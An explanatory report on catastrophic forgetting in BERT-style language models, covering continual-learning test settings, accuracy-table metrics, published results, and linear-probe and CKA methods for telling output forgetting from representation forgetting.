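# Catastrophic forgetting in BERT-style language models: are old tasks lost from the representations or only from the outputs?

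## What does it mean for a language model to forget a task?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose, quickly and drastically, what they learned earlier when they learn something new. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that one network can learn two tasks well if training mixes their examples, but loses the first task if it learns the second afterward. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain the forgetting. Since new data tend to arrive after a model has finished training, companies often retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, at considerable expense.

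### BERT, its encoder and its output layer

Much of the research on forgetting in language models uses BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018 and which is small by current standards. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network in which every layer lets each word of a text draw information from the other words. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, rather than generating text. The smaller of the two versions that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT* has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million adjustable parameters. A classification token, CLS, stands in front of every text. It corresponds to no word, and its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the text.

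Training has two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the developers hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of text (about 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia) and trained the network to restore them. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source document, the only exercise that used the CLS vector. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the network is fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and lets all 110 million parameters change.

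Fine-tuning for classification adds a single new component, the output layer. Everything beneath it is the encoder, the part that turns a text x into its CLS vector h(x), also called the representation of x. The output layer holds one weight vector w for each class, with the same 768 entries as the representation. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the class a score, written w · h(x). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

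P(a | x) = exp(w_a · h(x)) / Σ_c exp(w_c · h(x))

Here a is the class in question, and the sum in the denominator runs over every class c being compared. The model picks the class with the highest score, so a good score for the right class doesn't help if another class scores higher.

### One task after another

Devlin and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model for each task, so training on one task cannot affect another. Forgetting becomes possible when a single model learns several tasks.

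Suppose a model is trained on three tasks in order. The first is to sort news stories into four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology), the second is to predict the star rating of a product review, from one to five, and the third is to assign encyclopedia entries to 14 categories such as company, athlete or plant. All three belong to a standard test sequence for continual learning in language. *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (Tao, Feng and Zhao, 2023) uses them with a second set of reviews and a set of questions sorted by topic, taking 115,000 training texts from each of the five datasets.

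In sequential fine-tuning, the model trains first on the news stories, then on the reviews, then on the encyclopedia entries. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on a small batch of examples from the current task and slightly adjusts every parameter, in both the encoder and the output layer, to reduce that error. After the first task, the error no longer includes any news stories, so nothing keeps the parameters near the values that suited news. Many methods try to improve on this procedure. Replay, for instance, mixes a few stored examples of old tasks into later training.

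### Three ways to set the test

After training on a third task, a model is tested on a report of a tennis final. How hard the test is depends on which answers the model can choose from. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, separated three settings that earlier studies had often mixed up.

In the task-incremental setting, the model receives the task along with the text, so it chooses among only the four news topics when classifying a news item. In the class-incremental setting, it receives the text alone and chooses among all 23 classes. Suppose the output layer gives the tennis report a score of 4 for "sports", 2 for "business" and 7 for the encyclopedia category "athlete", with the other classes too low to matter. In the task-incremental setting, the model predicts "sports" with a probability of 88%. In the class-incremental setting, it predicts "athlete",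 and the probability of "sports" drops below 5%. The encoder and the weight vectors are the same in both cases, so an evaluation could find that the model remembers the news task or that it has forgotten it, depending on the setting.

In the domain-incremental setting, the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes. For example, a model might learn to rate product reviews from Amazon and then restaurant reviews from Yelp, using the same five ratings for both. The model is not told which task an input belongs to, but it does not need to work this out.

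*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) formally defines the difference between the three types. Let X be the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task. In task-incremental learning, the model learns a function from X × C to Y. In domain-incremental learning, it learns a function from X to Y. In class-incremental learning, it learns a function from X to C × Y, because the answer has to include the task as well as the label.

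Measured forgetting can depend heavily on the experimental setting. Van de Ven and Tolias trained a small network on handwritten digits in five successive pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) with no protection against forgetting. Average accuracy at the end was 87% in the task-incremental setting, 59% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. Training on the data from all tasks so far gave about 98% or more in each. Guessing yields 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third. A network that classified only the two most recent digits correctly would score about 20% in the class-incremental setting.

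Researchers use these names loosely, which makes papers hard to compare. Tao and colleagues call their experiments task-incremental, yet their model has one output layer that chooses among all 33 classes of the five datasets. Under the definitions above, this is mainly class-incremental learning, with a domain-incremental element because the two review datasets share their rating labels. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, follow the stricter usage, giving the model the task's identity in one setting and withholding it in the other, but they still describe the result of Tao and colleagues as task-incremental. The similar term "task-based" learning means only that the training data arrive task by task with clear boundaries, regardless of how the model is tested. This report classifies experiments by whether the model has the task's identity at test time.

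### The accuracy table

Forgetting is a change over time, so one final score cannot measure it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on all tasks each time it finishes training on one, and recording the results in a square table. Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, applied this method to language models. The entry A(t,i) is the model's accuracy on task i after training on task t, measured as the percentage of test texts it labels correctly.

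For the running example, invented but not implausible figures might look like this:

| After training on | News | Reviews | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News | 92 | – | – |
| 2. Reviews | 30 | 60 | – |
| 3. Encyclopedia | 4 | 11 | 99 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the model has learned it, and each column shows how accuracy on that task changes with later training. The dashes mark tasks that the model has not yet been trained on. A full table has numbers there too, which researchers use to compute forward transfer, or how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

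Two summary figures come from the table. With T tasks in all, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σ A(T,i), for i from 1 to T

In the example this is (4 + 11 + 99) / 3 = 38%. Backward transfer is the average change on the old tasks between the moment of learning and the end of the sequence:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (A(T,i) − A(i,i)), for i from 1 to T−1

The score on news changed by 4 − 92 = −88 points and the score on reviews by 11 − 60 = −49, so backward transfer, the average of these changes, is (−88 − 49) / 2 = −68.5 points. Researchers call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting. The value can be positive if training on a later task improves performance on an earlier one.

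Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough by itself. A second model that learned the news task and then almost nothing, with final scores of 92%, 11% and 11%, also has an average accuracy of 38%. Its backward transfer is zero if it scored 11% on reviews all along, because it had not learned that task in the first place. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point with two tasks. Scores of 0% and 100% have the same average as 100% and 0%, but one model has forgotten the first task completely and the other was too rigid to learn the second. Studies therefore usually report the average together with some measure of change.

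### From arithmetic networks to BERT

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that learning a new task can destroy a neural network's performance on an old one. The field's founders had expected some disturbance, but in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that it would be mild, because the many small changes needed for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums with a one in them (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the sums with a two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting catastrophic because people who learn one list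 of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first only gradually.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of how people recognise items they have studied, and none of the variants he tried removed it. French traced the problem to the network's use of a single set of weights to store everything it has learned. Sharing weights lets the network generalise to new cases, but it also means that any change to the weights can affect all of its knowledge.

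Researchers began to doubt that the old knowledge had really vanished almost as soon as the forgetting was discovered. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's network and reproduced the forgetting. The network first learned 16 sums with a one, then trained on sums with a two. It still solved an average of 8.6 of the ones after a single pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five passes. They then applied a test that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had devised for human memory a century earlier, which measures how much time a learner saves when relearning old material. After 40 passes through the twos, the network solved 12.5% of the ones. Three passes of retraining on the ones raised this to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

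A network might relearn sums containing a one quickly just because they are easy, so Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained theirs on a mix of these old sums and sums containing a three, which it had never seen. Progress on the two sets was similar for the first five passes, but over 25 passes the network made significantly fewer errors on the old sums. A fresh network that learned both sets from the start showed no difference between them. So the first network's weights still held something useful about the old sums even when nearly all its answers to them were wrong.

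The result did not hold in every case. French reports that later work found forgetting that was not "shallow" in this sense, and his review describes a negative result from the same test on rats. The animals learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and they relearned the 40-second interval no faster than if nothing had survived. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French also summarised a workshop at which Hetherington showed that prior training on a large body of similar items could almost eliminate the interference. BERT's pretraining on billions of words is similar preparation on a much larger scale.

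### Lost, or only out of reach?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether forgetting happened in the encoder or the output layer, because each answer depends on both. Suppose accuracy on news falls from 92% to 4%, as in the example. Training on reviews and encyclopedia entries may have changed the encoder so much that sport stories and business stories now produce indistinguishable vectors, in which case no output layer could tell them apart. But the vectors may also still form four separate groups, while the weight vectors for the news topics no longer point towards them or newer classes such as "athlete" score higher than the news topics.

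In 2022, Wu and colleagues asked whether BERT forgets tasks because it fails to keep its inner representations, or whether the representations hardly suffer and the classifier is the bottleneck. Tao and colleagues suspected the classifier because an earlier study by Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had restored a BERT model's performance on old tasks by replaying only 100 stored examples, which amounts to four training steps at the usual batch size. Tao and colleagues thought it implausible that a model could rebuild all its knowledge of a task in four steps.

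Output forgetting is a fall in observed accuracy, the accuracy on the old task that the model reaches with its own output layer after training on the whole sequence of tasks. Representation forgetting is a decline in how much information about the old task can be recovered from the encoder's vectors. Researchers estimate it by training a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the frozen encoder. The type of forgetting affects how much retraining the model needs. For the 23 classes of the running example, the output layer contains 23 × 768 = 17,664 weights, while the encoder has about 110 million parameters. If only the output layer is damaged, a brief round of training on a modest number of old examples could repair it, whereas a damaged encoder would have to learn the old task again.

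## How much do BERT-style models forget, judged by their answers?

Measuring output forgetting requires only the model's answers on old test sets. In 2022 Wu and colleagues measured it in five pretrained models of BERT's generation: BERT itself; RoBERTa, which has almost the same architecture but a revised pretraining procedure; ALBERT, whose layers all share one set of weights; GPT-2, which generates text from left to right; and XLNet, which predicts words in varying orders so that it can use context on both sides. ALBERT has about 12 million parameters, and the others have between 110 and 125 million.

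### Many small tasks in a row

CLINC150 has 150 types of request to a digital assistant, with 100 examples of each. Maven has 163 types of event, and WebRED has 243 types of relation between things mentioned in a text. A few common classes dominate both Maven and WebRED, especially WebRED. Wu and colleagues split each dataset's classes at random into tasks of ten classes, which makes 15 tasks for CLINC150, about 16 for Maven and about 24 for WebRED.

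They trained each model in six ways. Sequential fine-tuning serves as the lower bound. Joint training, in which the model sees the data of all tasks together, serves as the upper bound. The other four methods try to protect old tasks:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.
- Hard attention to the task (HAT) learns a mask for each task that reserves part of the network for it. It needs the task's identity to choose the mask, so it works only in the task-incremental setting.
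- Experience replay (ER) is replay in its simplest form.
- DERPP also replays old examples, and in addition penalises drift in the scores that the model used to give them.

BERT's average accuracy after the last task, in per cent, was as follows.

| Setting | Dataset | Sequential | EWC | HAT | ER | DERPP | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | CLINC150 | 15.09 | 12.11 | – | 82.13 | 86.29 | 95.69 |
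| Class-incremental | Maven | 7.62 | 6.85 | – | 57.06 | 50.38 | 99.81 |
| Class-incremental | WebRED | 4.21 | 4.02 | – | 36.11 | 29.42 | 69.78 |
| Task-incremental | CLINC150 | 51.22 | 41.71 | 34.56 | 92.00 | 94.71 | 97.07 |
| Task-incremental | Maven | 31.24 | 24.18 | 33.53 | 39.74 | 66.40 | 99.98 |
| Task-incremental | WebRED | 15.75 | 21.00 | 21.11 | 59.86 | 47.47 | 95.56 |

A model that labels the most recent task perfectly and gets everything else wrong scores 1/15, or 6.7%, on CLINC150, about 6% on Maven and about 4% on WebRED. BERT's class-incremental scores on Maven and WebRED are barely above these scores. Its 15.09% on CLINC150 equals the score from labeling a little over two of the 15 tasks perfectly.

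The task-incremental setting has a similar yardstick. The model chooses among only ten classes, so guessing gets about one answer in ten right. A model that answered the last task perfectly and guessed on all the others would score about 16% on CLINC150 and Maven and 14% on WebRED, though it could do somewhat better on the two unbalanced datasets by favouring common classes. The next table compares these yardsticks with the scores of all five models after sequential fine-tuning.

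| Model | Class-incr. CLINC150 | Class-incr. Maven | Class-incr. WebRED | Task-incr. CLINC150 | Task-incr. Maven | Task-incr. WebRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| BERT | 15.1 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 51.2 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-2 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa | 14.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| XLNet | 8.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
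| Last task only | 6.7 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 |

ALBERT scores close to the yardstick in every column. In the task-incremental setting, the other models retain some of what they learned. BERT and RoBERTa retain the most on CLINC150, but BERT's 51.22% there is little more than half of what joint training reaches. Confusion between tasks cannot explain this loss, because BERT often picked the wrong class even when its choices were limited to the correct task's ten classes. Wu and colleagues then probed BERT's layers one by one to find out whether the loss came from the encoder or the output layer.

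Of the four protective methods, only those with replay helped much. BERT scored lower with EWC than with no protection in five of the six rows. Replay worked best on balanced data. In the class-incremental setting, ER reached 86% of the joint score on CLINC150, 57% on Maven and 52% on WebRED. BERT's task-incremental ER score on Maven (39.74%) looks wrong because it is lower than its class-incremental score (57.06%). Knowing the task should only help, and it raised the score by about 20 points for each of the other four models, so BERT's figure is probably from a failed run or a misprint.

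### Classification and question answering

The most severe forgetting occurred on a shorter sequence of much larger tasks. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the sequence of five text classification datasets that Tao and colleagues later adopted. BERT trained on one dataset after another, seeing each text once, with a single output layer and no indication of which dataset a text came from. Across four random orders of the datasets, final accuracy on the first dataset was 1.1% in one order and 0.0% in the other three. Accuracy over all five datasets averaged 18.4%, compared with 73.6% for a model trained on them jointly.

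They ran the same test on four question answering tasks from three datasets, using F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one. The average F1 was 53.1 after sequential fine-tuning and 67.8 after joint training. The next table compares the final score on the first dataset of each order with the score of a separate BERT trained only on that dataset. The separate model's score approximates the score on the first dataset before the later training.

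| First dataset in the order | Trained alone | End of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (two orders) | 50.7 | 1.1 and 0.0 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| News stories | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| QuAC | 54.3 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 86.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA, web part | 62.4 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | 62.3 | 55.5 |

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer. In this kind of question answering, the model marks the stretch of a passage that answers the question. All four tasks share an output layer with only two weight vectors, one scoring each token as a possible start of the answer and the other as a possible end. Each token is scored only against other tokens in the same passage. In classification, every new dataset adds its own classes. While the model trains on reviews, news topics are never the right answer, so training keeps lowering their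 scores.

One of the classification orders supports this explanation. In that order, the Amazon reviews came fourth and the Yelp reviews, which use the same rating labels, came last. Final accuracy on Amazon was 57.9%, close to the 60.1% of a model trained on Amazon alone. In another order, a dataset of questions sorted by topic followed Amazon, and final accuracy on Amazon was 4.3%. However, the two review datasets also have similar content, so the shared labels may not be the only reason accuracy on Amazon stayed high when Yelp came last.

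Sharing an output layer between tasks does not always prevent forgetting either. QuAC consists of questions that a student asks a teacher in a dialogue about a Wikipedia article. When a model was trained on QuAC last, right after SQuAD, its F1 score on SQuAD ended at 45.6, compared with 86.1 for a model trained on SQuAD alone. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, so it is less likely than accuracy to fall to zero.

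The 18.4% average for classification overstates forgetting somewhat, because much of BERT's poor performance on the encyclopedia entries was a failure to learn them. BERT reached only 30.5% on these entries when it trained on them alone, though joint training brought it to 95.9%. In the order that ended with this dataset, it scored 8.1% on entries it had just trained on, and the average for that order was 4.5%.

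### What pretraining changes

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, used the same five classification datasets but told the model which task each example belonged to. BERT finished with an average accuracy of 67.6%, versus 18.4% in the earlier experiment. Task identity does not account for the whole 49-point gap, because the training settings also differed and BERT initially learned the datasets better. Its accuracy right after training on each dataset averaged 78.4%, compared with 60.7% for the single-dataset models of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues.

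Mehta and colleagues tested whether pretraining itself reduces forgetting by comparing two copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters. One started from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. They measured forgetting as the fall from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over the old tasks. The random copy forgot 36.7 points and the pretrained copy 16.7. The pretrained copy was also slightly more accurate right after learning each task (77.7% against 73.6%), so it didn't forget less just because it had less accuracy to lose. Even with replay, the random copy forgot 21.6 points, more than the pretrained copy did without any protection.

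Their explanation concerns the shape of the error around the weights that the model reaches on a task. Let L₁ be the error on the first task, w₁ the weights after training on it, w₂ the weights after the second task, and Δw = w₂ − w₁ the change between them. Near w₁ the slope of L₁ is close to zero, so the rise in error depends mainly on the curvature:

L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δw‖²

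H is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁ at w₁, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. A weight change of a given size can do less damage where the error surface is flatter. Mehta and colleagues estimated flatness by searching a small neighbourhood of the weights for the largest rise in error. On the five text datasets, this sharpness measure was 129.0 for the pretrained model and 213.6 for the randomly initialised one. With a neighbourhood half as wide, the gap was much smaller (28.3 against 32.7). The evidence is weaker for text than for images, where pretraining lowered sharpness more than tenfold. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a training method that deliberately seeks flat regions cut BERT's forgetting from 13.6 to 9.5 points.

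### Do larger models forget less?

On the five datasets, forgetting fell as model size increased, from 16.7 points for DistilBERT to 13.6 for BERT and 10.2 for the 336-million-parameter version of BERT. RoBERTa, which is about as large as the ordinary BERT but was pretrained on more varied text, forgot 9.5 points. Mehta and colleagues concluded that larger size and more varied pretraining text both reduce forgetting.

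Their longer test did not show this for sequential fine-tuning. On 15 varied text tasks with at most about 14,000 training examples each, DistilBERT lost 18.8 points of accuracy, BERT 19.2, RoBERTa 21.0 and the large BERT 23.4. The larger models had learned more, with accuracy right after each task averaging 75.7% for the large BERT and 64.4% for DistilBERT. Their final accuracy was also higher, at 53.8% for the large BERT and 47.0% for DistilBERT. Ranking models by points lost can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by final accuracy.

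The strongest early evidence for an effect of size came from images. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) fine-tuned pretrained image models on five classes of pictures and then on five others. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five classes, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Image models of another type showed no clear benefit from size when they were not pretrained. In a preliminary language experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned generative models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best combined performance on the two improved with size.

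Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend in models that generate text. They trained versions of the BLOOMZ model on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying a text or producing a headline, and measured how much general knowledge the models kept. The average relative loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, grew from 9.54% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.37% at 7.1 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started higher. The scores support this explanation, since guessing yields 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. The smallest model began at 27.19% and had little room to fall, while the largest fell from 33.08% to 25.61%.

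*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids unequal starting points by pretraining generative models of different sizes to the same error on pretraining text, then fine-tuning them on new text. The larger models forgot less of the pretraining text. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. Marek and colleagues attribute both results to spare capacity. In their account, a small model trained on a huge amount of text has little room left and must overwrite old knowledge to store anything new. Lack of room probably doesn't explain BERT's losses on CLINC150, however, since the same network reached 95.69% on all 150 classes when trained on them jointly.

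## How can one test whether knowledge is still inside a model?

A classifier can lose all its accuracy on a task while its encoder loses no information. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose that training on a new task only reorders the entries of the representation, in the same way for every input. The old weight vectors then multiply the wrong entries, and accuracy on the old task collapses. Reordering the weights in the same way would restore every score exactly.

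Suppose a model represents a tennis report as (3, 1) and has the weight vectors (1, 0) for "sports" and (0, 1) for "business". The scores are 3 for "sports" and 1 for "business", so the model picks "sports". If later training swaps the two entries of the representation, it becomes (1, 3) and the model picks "business". Swapping the entries of both weight vectors restores the original scores.

The same holds for any linear change that can be undone. If the new representation is T h(x), where T is an invertible matrix, the weight vector (T⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same score that w gave before:

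((T⁻¹)ᵀw) · (T h(x)) = w · h(x)

A fair test of the encoder is therefore to find the best output layer for it in its present state.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is an attempt to find that layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the point of interest, such as the end of the task sequence.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that none of its parameters can change.
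3. Replace the output layer with a new one that has random weights.
4. Train only the new layer, on the old task's training set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the old task's test set.

Tao and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 5,000 training examples and probed each one for every task, including tasks the model had not reached yet. The scores on those later tasks provide a baseline because they measure how well the encoder separates the classes before it trains on them.

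The probe has a single layer because a simpler probe has less influence on the result. For the four news topics, it has only 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights. But a linear probe can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so a low score may mean either that the information is gone or that it survives in a form the probe cannot use.

Probe scores from different studies are not always comparable. Tao and colleagues train a separate probe for each task, so each probe only has to tell sports from business, for instance. Zheng and colleagues train one probe on all tasks, and it has the harder job of choosing among all their classes. They also report that the probe does much worse unless the training data from all tasks are mixed, presumably because the probe itself would otherwise forget the earlier tasks.

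In both designs the probe trains on the old task's labels, so it can learn some of the task itself. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this in an experiment with an artificial grammar. The model first learns a full set of rules, then trains on text from which some rules are missing. The researchers fit the probe only on sequences that use the remaining rules and test it on sequences that use a deleted rule, so a high score cannot come from the probe having learned the deleted rules. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may still represent the deleted rules but differently from the others.

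### Output forgetting and representation forgetting

With A(t,i) as in the accuracy table, let P(t,i) be the accuracy on task i of a probe trained on the encoder as it stood after task t. The two kinds of forgetting are then:

| Output forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|
| A(i,i) − A(t,i) | P(i,i) − P(t,i) |

Output forgetting and representation forgetting are both positive when performance falls. Backward transfer is the average output forgetting with the sign reversed. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls the two quantities shallow and deep forgetting and subtracts in the opposite order, so a loss is negative.

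Davari and colleagues introduced the probe-based measure with experiments on images. In one, they divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes and trained an 18-layer network on them without pretraining. They gave the network the task identity at test time, so random guessing would be 10% accurate. The table tracks accuracy on the first task, in per cent, for sequential fine-tuning, replay and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which stores no old data but penalises drift from the earlier network's outputs.

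| Training method | Right after task 1 | After task 10, own output layer | After task 10, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

With sequential fine-tuning, the network's own accuracy fell by 61.4 points. The probe, a new output layer, ended 17.4 points below the original accuracy, so it recovered about 44 of the 61 points. Davari and colleagues describe this kind of forgetting as minimal, which understates a 17-point loss. Methods also differ less on probe accuracy. The best replay method beats sequential fine-tuning by 40.5 points on observed accuracy but by only 11.2 points on probe accuracy.

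Model size also affects probe accuracy more than observed accuracy. Making the network four times as wide raised probe accuracy after sequential fine-tuning from 64.8% to 70.5%, but observed accuracy only from 20.8% to 21.2%. Someone who looked only at the model's answers could conclude that extra width does not reduce forgetting.

In the second main experiment, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 71.6% accuracy on it. After further training on bird species, its ImageNet accuracy was 50.9%, while a probe of its representations reached 64.5%. With LwF, the two figures were 63.6% and 67.2%. LwF therefore beat plain fine-tuning by 12.7 points when measured by the network's answers and by 2.7 points when measured by the probe.

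One of their results shows that probe accuracy doesn't measure only memory. In a variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network trained online, going through each task's data only once, and scored 18.6% on the first task right after learning it. At the end of the sequence, a probe scored 39.8% on the same task. The network didn't have this extra accuracy when it finished the first task, so it must come from the probe's own training or from what later tasks added to the encoder. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) develops this objection and takes a much less favourable view of how well representations survive.

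### Four kinds of probe

A probe can be something other than an ordinary linear layer, and Zheng and colleagues compared four types on BERT and on generative models. In the table, h is the representation of a text, w_c is a trained weight vector for class c, and μ_c is the class's prototype, the average representation of its training texts. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

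| Probe | Score for class c | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w_c · h | yes |
| Cosine linear | cos(w_c, h) | yes |
| Prototype | μ_c · h | no, only averaging |
| Cosine prototype | cos(μ_c, h) | no, only averaging |

The linear probe scored highest across models and datasets, the plain prototype probe generally scored lowest, and the two cosine probes fell in between. A researcher who used only prototypes could thus judge an encoder to be poor even though it scores well with a linear probe.

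Zheng and colleagues attribute the ranking to the geometry of the representations. In the pretrained models they examined, the vectors of different texts point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone that also contains the class averages. The classes differ by a small amount on top of a large component that all texts share.

An invented example with two entries shows the problem. Let the average for class A be (10, 1) and the average for class B be (11, −1), and take a text from class A with the vector (10, 1). The prototype probe gives A a score of 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 and B a score of 10 × 11 − 1 × 1 = 109, so it picks B. The first entry is large for every text and carries almost no information about the class, yet it decides the outcome because B's average is slightly longer. The cosine prototype probe removes the effect of length and narrowly picks A, with a score of 1.00 against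 0.98. A trained linear probe can give the first entry zero weight. With weights (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B, the scores are 1 and −1, so it picks A.

The trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular to the representations, as this account predicts. Zheng and colleagues add that pretraining favours linear readout, because a language model predicts a word by taking the dot product of its representation with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. The lengths of these word vectors vary widely and probably carry useful information, which would explain why the cosine version of the linear probe does worse. However, they measured the cone in pretrained models before any fine-tuning, which may change its shape.

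Their description of the prototype probe is also ambiguous. In one place they describe it as a linear layer whose weights are the class averages, as in the table, and in another as a rule that picks the class whose average is nearest. The two rules can give different answers unless all the averages have the same length. In the example, class A's average is nearest, so the second rule gives the right answer.

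Prototypes are still a good option when few old examples are available. Davari and colleagues trained a network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. They then classified images by the nearest class average, using five images per class to compute each average. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0% at the end of the sequence, compared with 20.8% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning.

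### Testing layer by layer

Researchers can attach a probe to any layer to find where in the network information about an old task becomes harder to read. In an earlier version of this idea, *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020) froze an image network up to a chosen layer, reset everything above it to random values and retrained that upper part on the data of all tasks. They then compared the result with a network trained on all tasks together from the start. If the retrained network performs worse, that suggests damage in the frozen part. Because the retrained part can have several layers, it can use information that a linear probe would miss, but it can also learn more of the tasks itself.

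In models that generate text, a classification probe may miss knowledge that would show up in free-form answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) therefore trains a small decoder at each layer to produce text, and applies these decoders to models from which developers had tried to remove specific knowledge.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a test that needs no new training. After an image network had learned a second task, they reset some of its layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers just before the output layer raised accuracy on the first task far more than resetting the layers nearest the input. This shows which weight changes caused the forgetting, but not whether the changed layers still hold the old information in another form.

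### Measuring how far the representations have moved

Another approach compares the representations of the same inputs before and after later training. The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be two tables of representations, with one row per input, after subtracting the average from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 if later training only reorders, rotates or uniformly rescales the vectors, so it passes the test of the opening example. It can drop sharply, however, if one entry of every vector grows a hundredfold, although dividing the matching weights by a hundred would restore every score.

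Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu used CKA on a network that learned five classes of CIFAR-10 (a similar collection with ten classes) and then the other five. Davari and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes. Observed accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%. The next table shows probe accuracy on that task and the CKA values from the original experiment for each block of layers.

| Block, from input to output | Probe after task 1 (%) | Probe after task 2 (%) | CKA |
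|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 0.22 |

CKA measures how much a representation has changed, not whether the change helped or harmed the old task. In the fifth block, CKA suggests an almost complete change, but the probe's score fell by only about one point. In the first two blocks, CKA fell a little below 1, as it would if the representation had been damaged, but the probe's score rose slightly.

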